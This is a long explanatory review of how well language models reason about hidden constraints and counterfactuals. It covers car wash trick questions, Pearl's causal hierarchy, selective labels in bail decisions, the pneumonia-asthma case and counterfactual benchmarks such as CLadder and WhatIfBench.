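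Naming the task seems to have been the step that mattered. In all 17 correct answers, the model had written that the car needed to get to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones it had written about getting the person there. A step that made the model state the trip's purpose was more useful than facts about the car.

The gain disappeared in a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested the same four steps on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when the steps were in a ten-line prompt. When they were part of a job-interview coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines, it answered correctly 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another.

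Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to give its conclusion before it has reasoned. In a separate trial, the model opened with "Walk", worked through the four steps, realised that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. This explanation doesn't fit the main experiment very well, because none of the 20 answers with the first profile mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model hadn't just reached the right conclusion too late. The long prompt also asked for answers of 30 to 60 words and cast the model as a job candidate, and either could have interfered with its reasoning. Both studies used one question and one family of models, and the second compared only two lengths of prompt.

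### Removing the reason to drive

A model that always recommends driving would pass every one of these car wash tests. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden constraint. Someone who has to move a couch needs a vehicle, for example, but someone with a lamp can carry it. Trained volunteers confirmed that the edit reversed the sensible answer. The score, called selectivity, is

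S = p(A) − p(R),

where p(A) is how often the model respects the constraint when it applies, and p(R) is how often it behaves as if the constraint applied after the edit has removed it. A model that always drives has an S of 0, and a perfect one has an S of 1.

The table gives the percentage of sensible answers for six of the ten models. The last column covers the 16 questions in which an object has to be at the destination, as the car does at the car wash.

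| Model | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Car wash type, constraint applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 88.3% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 81.6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 77.4% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 69.4% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 60.6% | 28% |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 90.2% | – |

All ten models made more mistakes when the constraint was gone than when it applied. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint but applied absent ones in 18% of its answers, about twice the human rate. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, with an S of 0.876 against 0.867. The human figure is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions.

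They also measured how strongly seven open models preferred "walk" to "drive" as the distance grew from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would choose driving at every distance. Six of the seven preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need for the car shifted their answers towards driving by roughly the same amount at every distance, but at short distances the preference for walking was stronger. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the result does not show how they would answer if they could reason first.

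Paired questions also give reason to doubt that prompts fix the problem. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models. One prompt asked for the steps or resources the goal required, much like Jo's task step. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, and by just 0.04. A prompt to list the necessary conditions made GPT-5.4 apply constraints more often when they were absent and left its other answers almost unchanged. Jo's 100 correct answers out of 100 could partly reflect a similar shift, since Jo never asked about an errand for which walking was right.

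### Newer models

Much of the failure is specific to certain models and settings. In May 2026, chorrocks tried a version of the question once per setting in consumer chat apps (*The Carwash Test, Part II*). GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all failed with thinking switched off, and all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on. Claude Opus 4.7 passed. Li and colleagues left each model at its default reasoning setting, so GPT-5.4's 47% may not be its best possible score.

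Some models may also have learned the answer from the publicity. In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge*, the research scientist Marina Danilevsky says that people can no longer reproduce the failure because "It's been learned". Her claim was too sweeping, given the failures in May and July, but a correct answer to the car wash question is now poor evidence of common sense.

A broader set of questions is harder to memorize. SimpleBench has more than 200 everyday and trick questions about space, time and social situations. Claude Fable led an earlier version of its leaderboard with 81.9%, just below the human baseline of 83.7%. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 86.6%, according to a summary by Tabbit. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the baseline comes from nine people who answered only some of the questions, so the safest reading is that the best models now do about as well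 as people on this test. The car wash studies end in July 2026, so they cannot show whether any later model still fails.

### From trick questions to decisions

Low scores on trick questions are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues took questions that models had answered correctly and rewrote them until the models failed, and they state that their test does not estimate how common such failures are. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on a larger set of 142 everyday questions with hidden constraints, and the models answered 84.2% correctly on average. The average was 61.5% for the car wash type and between 82% and 93% for each of the other types.

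Failing the car wash questions predicts little about how a model handles other hidden conditions, even within the same test. In the paired test, GPT-5.4 got fewer than half of the car wash questions right, but it respected the constraint every time in the other four categories, such as when a shop is closed or doesn't offer the service. Its car wash failures therefore aren't good evidence that it couldn't see why a blizzard matters.

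The questions do show that a prominent detail can outweigh a fact the model would state correctly if asked. A report on the hiker that lists the broken window, the time of entry and the price of each missing item may have a similar effect to the figures about sand. How much this matters probably depends on the task. Asking a model whether the hiker has a defence reminds it to look for one, much like the instruction to check whether a task is possible, but a model that only sorts incoming reports by type of offence gets no such reminder.

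The opposite error could matter as much in court. Driving to a car wash to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, but a model that made the same error in a burglary case might excuse the burglar because it was snowing, even if he had a warm house next door.

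## Can a record of decisions show what would have happened otherwise?

Because the hiker broke in, his case file doesn't show what would have happened if he had spent the night outside. Bail files have a similar gap, which researchers have studied in more detail. A judge either releases or detains a defendant before trial, and the file never shows what the defendant would have done after the other decision.

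### Three levels of causal questions

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, sorts causal questions into three levels, called association, intervention and counterfactual. Pearl (2018) describes seven tasks that he thinks systems cannot do if they learn only associations. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines the levels exactly.

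For bail decisions, let D be 1 if the judge releases the defendant and 0 if she detains him. Let Y be 1 if the police arrest the defendant for a new offence within two years of the hearing, and 0 otherwise. Two years gives most detained defendants time to get out and reoffend.

An association is a pattern in what happened, such as P(Y = 1 | D = 1), the share of released defendants who reoffended. An intervention sets the decision regardless of the judge's opinion, so P(Y = 1 | do(D = 1)) is the share of defendants who would reoffend if the court released everyone. A counterfactual concerns people whose outcome is already known. If Y₀ is the outcome a person would have if detained, P(Y₀ = 1 | D = 1, Y = 1) is the probability that someone who was released and reoffended would also have reoffended after being detained.

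Bareinboim and colleagues derive associations, interventions and counterfactuals from a structural causal model, which has background factors U, a probability for each combination of their values, and a function for every observed variable. For bail, the decision is D = f(U) and the outcome is Y = g(D, U), where U covers everything about the judge and the defendant that the file leaves out. To get an association, one runs both functions as they are. To get an intervention, one replaces f with the constant 1, so that everyone goes free, and leaves g and U unchanged. To get a counterfactual, one keeps only the values of U that fit what happened, changes the decision, and computes Y again for those values.

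The first two levels can give different answers. Suppose 500 of 1,000 defendants have family who will supervise them, which the judge learns in court but nobody records. She releases 400 of these 500, and 10% of them reoffend. She releases only 100 of the other 500, and half of them reoffend. Of the 500 people she releases, 90 reoffend, so P(Y = 1 | D = 1) is 18%. If she had released all 1,000 and the same rates held, 50 people with family support and 250 without it would have reoffended, so P(Y = 1 | do(D = 1)) is 30%. A model fitted to the released defendants would estimate 18%, which is correct for the people this judge chooses to release but too low for what would happen if she released everyone.

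An association can even be the opposite of the true effect. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But 25% would survive if doctors gave the drug to everyone, and 40% if they gave it to no one. The drug helps patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest, and doctors mostly prescribe it to the resistant ones.

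### What the causal hierarchy theorem rules out

Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their causal hierarchy theorem that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the next level unanswered. Complete knowledge means knowing the exact probabilities, as if from an unlimited record, so neither more files nor more computing power would answer those questions.

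The proof starts with the true model and constructs a second model that matches it on every lower-level fact but differs on something higher up. For the step from association to intervention, such a model always exists. It can be built by removing the decision's effect on the outcome and having a hidden common cause produce the same pattern. For the step from intervention to counterfactual, the proof swaps the responses of two kinds of people with a small probability, which leaves every average the same.

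"Almost every" here means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions may still be common in practice. Models in which one thing has exactly no effect on another also have probability zero in this sense, yet people rely on facts of this kind all the time, for example that breaking a window does not change the weather.

The theorem also leaves many causal questions answerable, including some counterfactual ones. Suppose an experiment showed that 30% of all defendants would reoffend if released. Of the 1,000 defendants above, that is 300 people, and 90 of them are among those the judge released. The other 210 must be among the 500 she detained, so 42% of the detained group would have reoffended if she had released them.

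Added assumptions can close more of the gap. If the file did record family support, written x, and nothing else influenced both the judge's decision and reoffending, then

P(Y = 1 | do(D = 1)) = Σ P(Y = 1 | D = 1, x) · P(x),

which gives 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 30%, without any experiment. But no analysis of the file alone can confirm that nothing else influenced both. *Causal Inference* (2025), which compares three frameworks for such problems, treats the need for assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistics as part of what defines the field.

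The theorem applies to people as much as to machines. A judge who had only the files and made no further assumptions would be no more able than a model trained on them to tell what would have happened otherwise. If people do better with counterfactuals, it is because they use knowledge from outside the files, so the comparison depends on what else the machine has learned.

### Two models that fit the same data

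Even a perfect experiment leaves some counterfactual questions unanswered. Suppose a court tosses a coin to decide whether to release each defendant, and half of those released and half of those detained go on to reoffend. At least two explanations fit this result.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One half of the people | Always reoffend | Reoffend only if released |
| The other half | Never reoffend | Reoffend only if detained |
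| Reoffending among the released | 50% | 50% |
| Reoffending among the detained | 50% | 50% |
| Released reoffenders whom detention would have stopped | 0% | 100% |

In both models, each of the four combinations of decision and outcome makes up a quarter of the cases. Under model A, a man who went free and reoffended would also have reoffended if detained, while under model B, detention would certainly have prevented it. An experiment with a million defendants would not show which model is right, because each defendant receives only one decision. Bareinboim and colleagues use the same construction for a patient who took a treatment and died, where the two models lead to opposite conclusions about whether the treatment caused the death.

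Let a be the share of people who always reoffend, r the share who reoffend only if released, and d the share who reoffend only if detained. The reoffending rate is a + r among the released and a + d among the detained. The two rates were equal in the trial, which establishes only that r = d, so r could be anything from zero (model A) to one half (model B).

If the analyst also assumes that detention never causes anyone to reoffend, then d is zero, r must also be zero, and only model A remains possible. But this assumption may be wrong, because people can lose their jobs while in jail, and some may turn to crime as a result.

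Unequal reoffending rates narrow the range by themselves. Suppose 60% of the released and 20% of the detained reoffend. Let r be the share of people who would reoffend only if released, d the share who would reoffend only if detained, and a the share who would reoffend either way. Then a + r = 0.6 and a + d = 0.2, so r is 0.4 larger than d and must be between 0.4 and 0.6. The chance that detention would have stopped a given released reoffender is r/(a + r), which is therefore between two thirds and 100%. Such limits don't give an exact answer about one person, but they are sometimes tight enough for the decision at hand.

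A necessity defence may not need the third level. The hiker at the cabin door had to predict what would happen if he stayed outside, which is a question about an intervention. Where the law looks to what he believed, that prediction is what matters, and evidence about other people caught in storms can support it. The jury in *Dudley and Stephens* considered the harder question of whether the men would have survived otherwise.

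### Outcomes that only released defendants have

At a bail hearing, the judge is mainly concerned with the period before trial. New York law, for instance, tells judges to consider only whether the defendant will return to court, according to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017). The study used records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. These records show whether released defendants returned to court, but not whether detained defendants would have returned if released.

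Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Selective Labels Problem* that selective labels make algorithms hard to test, because released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants. If judges base their decisions partly on something missing from the file, the people they release will differ from the people they jail even when their files look the same. In the earlier example, 18% of released defendants reoffended, but 42% of those jailed would have reoffended if released.

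Testing on held-out data does not reveal the error, because the test cases also come only from released defendants. A model could score very well on them and still be badly wrong about those in jail. The same happens in lending, where only approved applicants can repay or default. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that tests on approved applicants misrepresent how accurate and fair credit models are for applicants as a whole.

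### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge are each assigned 100 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 20 fail to come back. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 14 fail to come back.

The researchers rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by the algorithm's predicted risk and detain the 20 riskiest on paper, which leaves 70 released, as many as the strict judge released. If 11 of those 20 had failed to come back, the algorithm's additional detentions would have left 9 failures per 100 defendants, compared with the strict judge's 14. The calculation doesn't require outcomes for jailed defendants, because it only moves people from release to detention, and the record shows what all of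 them did when free.

The comparison is fair only if chance decides which judge hears which case. Kleinberg and colleagues found that, within the same borough, courthouse, weekday and year, defendants' recorded characteristics were unrelated to the judge's leniency. They could not check unrecorded characteristics, but those seem unlikely to affect which judge was on duty. A fair comparison also requires that judges influence outcomes only through the decision to release. If the lenient judge also gave her defendants better reminders of their court dates, the algorithm would get credit for the effect of the reminders.

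The lenient judge must also have heard enough cases, and contraction cannot estimate outcomes at release rates higher than hers. It cannot show what would happen if the court released 95 people in 100, because nobody saw what the ten people she jailed would have done if released. The calculation keeps those ten in jail, even if the algorithm would have released some of them. The method therefore tests a combination of her detentions and the algorithm's. If she were unusually good at spotting the most dangerous defendants, her skill would improve the algorithm's results. Kleinberg and colleagues report evidence against this possibility.

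The researchers also estimated what would happen if the algorithm ranked everyone, which would mean releasing some people whom judges had jailed. They assigned these people the outcomes of released defendants with similar files. This assumes that whatever the judges knew beyond the files made no difference to the risk, an assumption that contraction avoids. The results were qualitatively similar under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges might have known.

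*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes contraction as a heuristic and reviews alternatives. One alternative assigns a bad outcome to any case that several decision-makers consistently reject. This could be harmful for exceptional cases, because if all the judges misjudge an unusual kind of defendant, their shared mistake becomes training data. Another treats the assignment of judges as an instrument, meaning that it shifts the decision by chance and affects the outcome only through that decision. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that Ben-Michael and colleagues have more recently clarified and improved the heuristics for testing systems on such data and applied their methods to a real criminal justice setting.

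Because judges are assigned to cases by chance, the record contains a natural experiment, and researchers can use it to answer some questions about what Pearl calls interventions. It still cannot show whether a particular jailed man would have returned to court if released.

A lenient judge would not help with the hiker's case either, because the unknown there is what would have happened if the hiker, rather than the court, had decided differently. Court files on break-ins cover people who broke in, so they contain few cases of people who stayed outside in a storm. The records of a mountain rescue service would be more useful.

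### Why asthma looked protective

Selective labels leave outcomes missing, but a record can mislead even when every outcome is present, because the outcomes partly reflect what people did about the risk. The best-known example is a project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that the hospital could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

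One of the methods produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real. Doctors regarded asthma as dangerous and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

The model estimated P(death | x), the probability that a patient with features x would die given the care such patients usually receive. The hospital needed P(death | do(home), x), the probability that the patient would die if sent home. If the hospital had used the first number to decide whom to send home, it might have withdrawn the care that made the number low.

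More accurate prediction would not have helped, because patients with asthma would again survive more often among new patients from the same hospitals, and a model that used the rule would score better than one that ignored it. On one of the project's data sets, neural networks clearly outperformed logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight, but the researchers still chose logistic regression for patients. They knew how to correct the neural networks for asthma, but they could not see what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have survived more often because doctors treated them aggressively.

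Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of model to 14,199 of the patients, 10.86% of whom had died. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect and edit each one. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, and it again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the researchers suspect have the same explanation.

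They suggest removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Either repair uses medical knowledge that the data set doesn't contain, which is the kind of added assumption the hierarchy theorem requires. The data also don't determine how far to raise the risk. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract about the same case, gives a second reason for the pattern: people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. If they arrive at an earlier stage of the illness, some of their advantage might remain even at home. The doctors offered both reasons as probable explanations, and the record alone can't show how much each contributed.

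Deleting the asthma column and training again might not work either. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing one feature can change the curves for other features correlated with it. Wheezing, for example, was another column in the same data, and the model could learn part of the asthma pattern from it.

Something similar could happen with bail. If judges release heavy drinkers only under close supervision, and the supervision works, the record will show heavy drinkers returning to court more reliably than other people. If a court relied on this pattern to release heavy drinkers without supervision, the pattern would soon disappear.

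### Learning to experiment from recordings

Pearl has argued that a system which only optimises some property of observed data remains at the level of association, however sophisticated it is. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the strongest reply in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They asked whether a system could learn from recordings how to run experiments, and then run its own in a new situation, much as a student might learn to be a scientist from a textbook.

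In the simplest test, five variables, A to E, influenced one another in ways that changed every round. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed what happened to the others, and then chose the best action for raising a target variable. The learning agent never acted during training and only learned to imitate the expert's recorded moves. D never influenced E in these recordings, even indirectly. The researchers then let the agent act in new rounds in which changing D was the best way, or part of the best way, to raise E. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the optimal strategy better than they matched simple rules of thumb or choices based on correlations.

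The agent could also choose what to test. In a version with ten variables, only five mattered in each round, and a cue showed the agent which five. It learned to experiment on just those five, even when it had never seen the expert test that combination.

In a harder task, the agent had to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. Agents learned this task more readily when they also learned to predict short explanations of each result. In one variant, the rewarded object in the training data was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the agent could not tell from the rewards which of the three mattered. Agents trained to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and likewise for colour and texture.

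Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever mattered. It could then handle cases that depended on the third, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

### How far the reply answers the theorem

These results show that a passively trained system can do more than repeat the causal relations in its training data. They do not contradict the theorem, because the agents had more than observations of an undisturbed system. The recordings they trained on showed an expert intervening, and the agents themselves intervened at test time. In a follow-up test, watching without intervening was not enough.

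A bail file also records interventions, since every release is an action with a consequence. But the expert in the experiment set every variable in turn, regardless of the likely result, whereas a judge releases the people she expects to return to court. If her reasons are missing from the file, her decisions do not work as experiments. Lampinen and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which Ortega and colleagues warn that imitating an expert can fail in general when hidden factors influence the expert's actions.

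A court system would also have few chances to experiment. It can't release a defendant to see what happens and then go back and detain him, and it can't send the hiker back into the storm. It could request more evidence, such as the temperature that night. That would help with unrecorded facts, but it is still observation. Even an agent free to experiment would still have to choose between models A and B, because experiments on groups don't determine what one person would have done. The tests used small, artificial systems, and Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more reliable strategies.

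The part of their reply about text applies best to courts. A clinical trial report describes an intervention and its result, so it is evidence about an intervention even for someone who only reads it. Text also explains why things happen, which can supply the assumptions that a table of data lacks. A language model has probably been trained on text saying that severe cold kills and that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so it may avoid the mistake of the pneumonia model, which learned from only 46 columns of patient data. The theorem allows this, but it means the answer depends on whether the text is right and applies to the case at hand.

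Later work has not settled how much language models gain from this. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that language models cannot generalise to counterfactual questions because they train only on factual data. In one example, they ask whether 6 is divisible by 2, then ask again supposing that 6 is prime. Their description of the training data seems too narrow, since novels, history books and court judgments are full of suppositions.

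The example also poses a different difficulty from the bail case. It requires reasoning about what follows from a supposition, and better models may be better at it. In the bail case, the record doesn't show whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, so even a model that reasoned perfectly from every supposition could lack the information to answer.

In their survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) note that researchers who test language models on "interventions" usually describe an action in words and ask for its likely effect, which differs from changing the process that produces the data. They also found that most tests draw on news, Wikipedia or general knowledge and few on legal case files, so a high score would be weak evidence about bail or necessity.

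## How well do current models reason about counterfactual situations?

Test scores for counterfactual reasoning are hard to compare because researchers use the term for at least three tasks. In some tests, the model has to follow altered rules, such as doing arithmetic in base nine instead of base ten. In others, it calculates an answer from a causal model that the question states in full. The most open-ended tests ask how a changed world would unfold and leave the model to supply the causes. A model can be good at one of these tasks and mediocre at another, so it matters which one a necessity case requires.

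### Following altered rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed one condition in each. For example, it moved addition from base 10 to other bases and swapped the knights and bishops at the start of a chess game. A model with a general procedure for addition should do about equally well in any base, but a model that had mostly memorised sums should do much worse in unfamiliar bases.

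Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and each column is worth nine times the column to its right. In an invented example, 27 + 35, the right-hand column adds up to twelve, which is one nine and three, so one writes 3 and carries 1. The left-hand column is then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 63. A model that uses base 10 instead will give 62.

GPT-4 got every two-digit sum right in base 10 but only 23.4% in base 9. With step-by-step reasoning, it got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It had mostly understood the instruction, since it correctly named the next number in base 9 90% of the time. It did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so familiarity with a base seems to have mattered more than its closeness to base 10.

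Sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 to 88.4%, so it could largely learn the altered rule from demonstrations. That model dates from March 2023, and the leading models of 2026 would very probably do much better without such help. Wu and colleagues expected people to manage the altered tasks given enough time, but did not test anyone.

### Calculating from a stated causal model

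CLadder, a benchmark that Zhijing Jin and other researchers introduced in 2023, asks yes-or-no questions about causes and probabilities. The following invented question requires the same kind of reasoning but leaves out the probabilities. A hiker freezes if the night is cold and he is outside. A water bottle on the cabin step freezes if the night is cold. The hiker slept in the cabin, and in the morning the bottle was frozen. Would he have frozen if he had slept outside?

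The frozen bottle shows that the night was cold. We keep that fact and suppose that the hiker was outside, regardless of why he actually went in. The rule for freezing then gives the answer "yes", though it would be "no" if the bottle had not frozen. The question supplies everything the calculation needs, so the theoretical limits on what a record can show do not prevent an answer.

*RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could still answer such questions after an added assumption changed one of the original statements. A program translated each question into code, altered the code and ran it to get the new correct answer. Accuracy on CLadder fell by about 20%, even for the best model from each of the three families shown. Adding irrelevant information lowered accuracy less.

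An added assumption also adds a step, but the extra length alone doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that models did worse on altered school mathematics problems with three steps than on the original problems with seven. About 7% of the altered problems of this type were faulty, which accounts for a little of the drop. OpenAI's o1, the strongest reasoning model in the study, held up best.

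Newer models do better on formal counterfactual questions. Lin and colleagues report that models scored close to chance on CounterBench, another set of these questions, when it appeared in 2025. In *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), six newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored between 77% and 86% on it. Some of the questions may have entered the models' training data since, but a rise this large suggests that much of the earlier weakness was specific to the models tested then.

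### When the premise contradicts a known fact

Some suppositions are harder because they contradict what the model has memorised. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris.

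Researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a causal statement, then asked whether one event causes another, so guessing would be right half the time. When the statement agreed with common knowledge, accuracy was at least 90%. When it added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy named Timmy eat vegetables, accuracy was between 60% and 75% without fine-tuning. When the statement contradicted common knowledge, accuracy fell to nearly 50%, and fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples helped only slightly.

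But some of the expected answers are debatable. In one item, the model must suppose that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, then say whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. Someone could reasonably answer "no", because that much rain might still rot the cacti. Similarly, in the Paris question, France built the Eiffel Tower for a world's fair in its capital, so if Paris had always been in Italy, there might be no tower. A supposition rarely specifies how much of the real world stays the same, and a model that makes different assumptions from the researchers will lose marks even if it reasons well.

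Pure logic avoids most of this ambiguity. If all felines are cats and all cats are Siamese, it follows that all felines are Siamese, even though that is false. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on six sets of reasoning problems. The models were right 72% of the time when the logical answer agreed with known facts and 58% when it did not, although the instructions told them to use only the premises. The gap did not widen with longer chains of reasoning, but it exceeded 30 percentage points for some forms of argument with negation.

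People make the same mistake, which psychologists call belief bias. Joishy and colleagues borrowed a remedy from research on people and had each model first label the conclusion as true or false in the real world. This narrowed the gap from 14 points to 7 and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. Making the conflict explicit apparently makes a model less likely to confuse whether a conclusion is true with whether it follows from the premises.

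Newer models can generally answer questions whose premises conflict with known facts. The six models that Wang and colleagues tested scored between 90% and 93% on IfQA, a set of questions that pose a counterfactual supposition and have short factual answers. Zhao and colleagues report in their survey that advanced models also do very well on CRASS, where each question usually changes one premise. They warn that this does not show how models would handle long cases involving several interacting events or unobserved facts.

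### Changing a premise and changing it back

Lin and colleagues put their explanation of such failures, that models train only on factual text, in formal terms. They write a question as a pair (T, Z), where T is 0 if the question keeps to the facts and 1 if it supposes something else, and Z is the rest of the question. Factual text gives the model examples of

P(Y | T = 0, Z),

the distribution of answers Y to factual questions. A counterfactual question asks for the answer under T = 1, where on their account the model has had no examples. It must recognise that the premise has changed and then work out what follows.

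A small experiment by Yamin and colleagues supports part of this explanation. They trained small models from scratch on invented facts, then fine-tuned them on questions with a changed premise. The models first learned to repeat whatever the premise mentioned, and never reliably learned to ignore an irrelevant premise. When the researchers mixed counterfactual questions into the original training, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest type of question. So training data can make a large difference. But the experiment doesn't show what causes commercial models' errors, because the fine-tuned models, unlike commercial ones, had seen no suppositions before fine-tuning.

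Good counterfactual test questions take a lot of work to write, so Lin and colleagues use a check that needs no answer key, which they call double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, invents a change and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. It passes if the third answer matches the first.

In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions. A quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analogue and the rest are OLED. Microsoft's small model Phi-4 correctly answered that 25 were OLED. It then changed the problem so that a promotion had sold five more smart TVs within the same total, which left 20 OLED sets. When it removed the promotion, it got 25 again. In another example, Phi-4 had to work out how many bouncy balls a woman had bought if her nephew now had 62 toys. It answered 14, then changed the total to 70 and answered 22. But when it restored the total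 to 62, it also reduced the number of stuffed animals from eight to six, so it answered 16 instead of 14, even though its arithmetic was correct.

Passing the check is weaker evidence than Lin and colleagues suggest, because it doesn't test the middle answer. A model that ignored the promotion and answered 25 three times would pass. One of their examples shows a related failure in a model they deliberately trained for too long. The model wrongly treated 55 as greater than 63, gave the wrong age for a man, failed to undo its change, and then repeated the wrong age, so its first and third answers matched.

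The check can also filter a model's answers during use. The model retries until its first and third answers agree, which took 3.97 attempts on average. On two sets of altered school mathematics problems, this substantially improved the results of most of the six small open models tested. Using the check as a reward in further training usually helped slightly more. Alibaba's Qwen models did worse on one of the two sets when the prompt contained worked examples, but improved on both when it contained only instructions. On altered programming problems, the method helped Meta's Llama models and harmed the others. With ordinary prompts, the models had only one attempt per question, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than from counterfactual reasoning.

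### How a changed world would unfold

Few counterfactual questions have answers that anyone can check. Public policy is a partial exception, because economists have measured the effects of many real policies. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested language models on such cases and found that they were right 79.6% of the time. Much of that accuracy came from one-sided yes-or-no questions, which the models answered correctly 98.7% of the time. Their accuracy was 69.3% when they had to choose between two directions of effect. Only 39% of answers were correct in one counterintuitive case, about fines for parents who collect their children late from daycare. Step-by-step reasoning helped mainly when the right answer was also the intuitive one.

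Wang and colleagues built WhatIfBench, a benchmark of 220 questions with no single right answer, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. They chose the questions from 611 candidates on websites such as Quora and an alternate history forum. Of the 220, 113 are about science and technology, 79 are about history and society, and 28 are about both.

Since no answer key is possible, the researchers graded the explanations. Suppose a model answers that without smartphones few people would have the internet in their pockets, so ride-hailing apps would find few customers, and taxi firms would keep their trade. GPT-5.4 breaks this into separate claims and draws arrows between them, which produces a causal graph. It then checks each causal arrow and asks whether the answer's own text supports it. The process score is

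supported causal links / all causal links.

GPT-5.4 also grades the answer from 1 to 10 on each of a list of criteria written for that question, such as whether it keeps to the premise and covers the main mechanisms. The rubric score is the average grade as a percentage of 10, and the final score is the average of the process and rubric scores. The table compares these results with the same models' scores on IfQA and CounterBench.

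| Model | IfQA | CounterBench | WhatIfBench: process | WhatIfBench: rubric | WhatIfBench: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.57 | 83.57 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.86 | 79.97 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.00 | 78.33 | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.43 | 85.71 | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 93.00 | 76.74 | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 |
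| GLM-5.1 | 89.71 | 80.00 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the best at formal calculation but only fourth at open questions, which is some evidence that the tasks call on different abilities.

The most common fault was a causal gap, where an answer gives a plausible consequence but not the steps that lead to it. For example, an answer might go straight from the missing smartphones to quieter city streets. Among answers with a final score below 60, between 49% (GPT-5.5) and 70% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) had a causal gap. Drift from the premise, such as later having people book taxis on their phones, was less common, affecting 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and between 30% and 39% of the other models'. These labels were derived from the same automatic grading, so they are not independent evidence of what went wrong.

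### How far the score depends on the grading

The model ranking is fairly robust. When Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.4 as grader, the order stayed the same and final scores changed by an average of 0.63 points. Asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers changed its score by less than a point. Answers that only restated the question scored 6.04.

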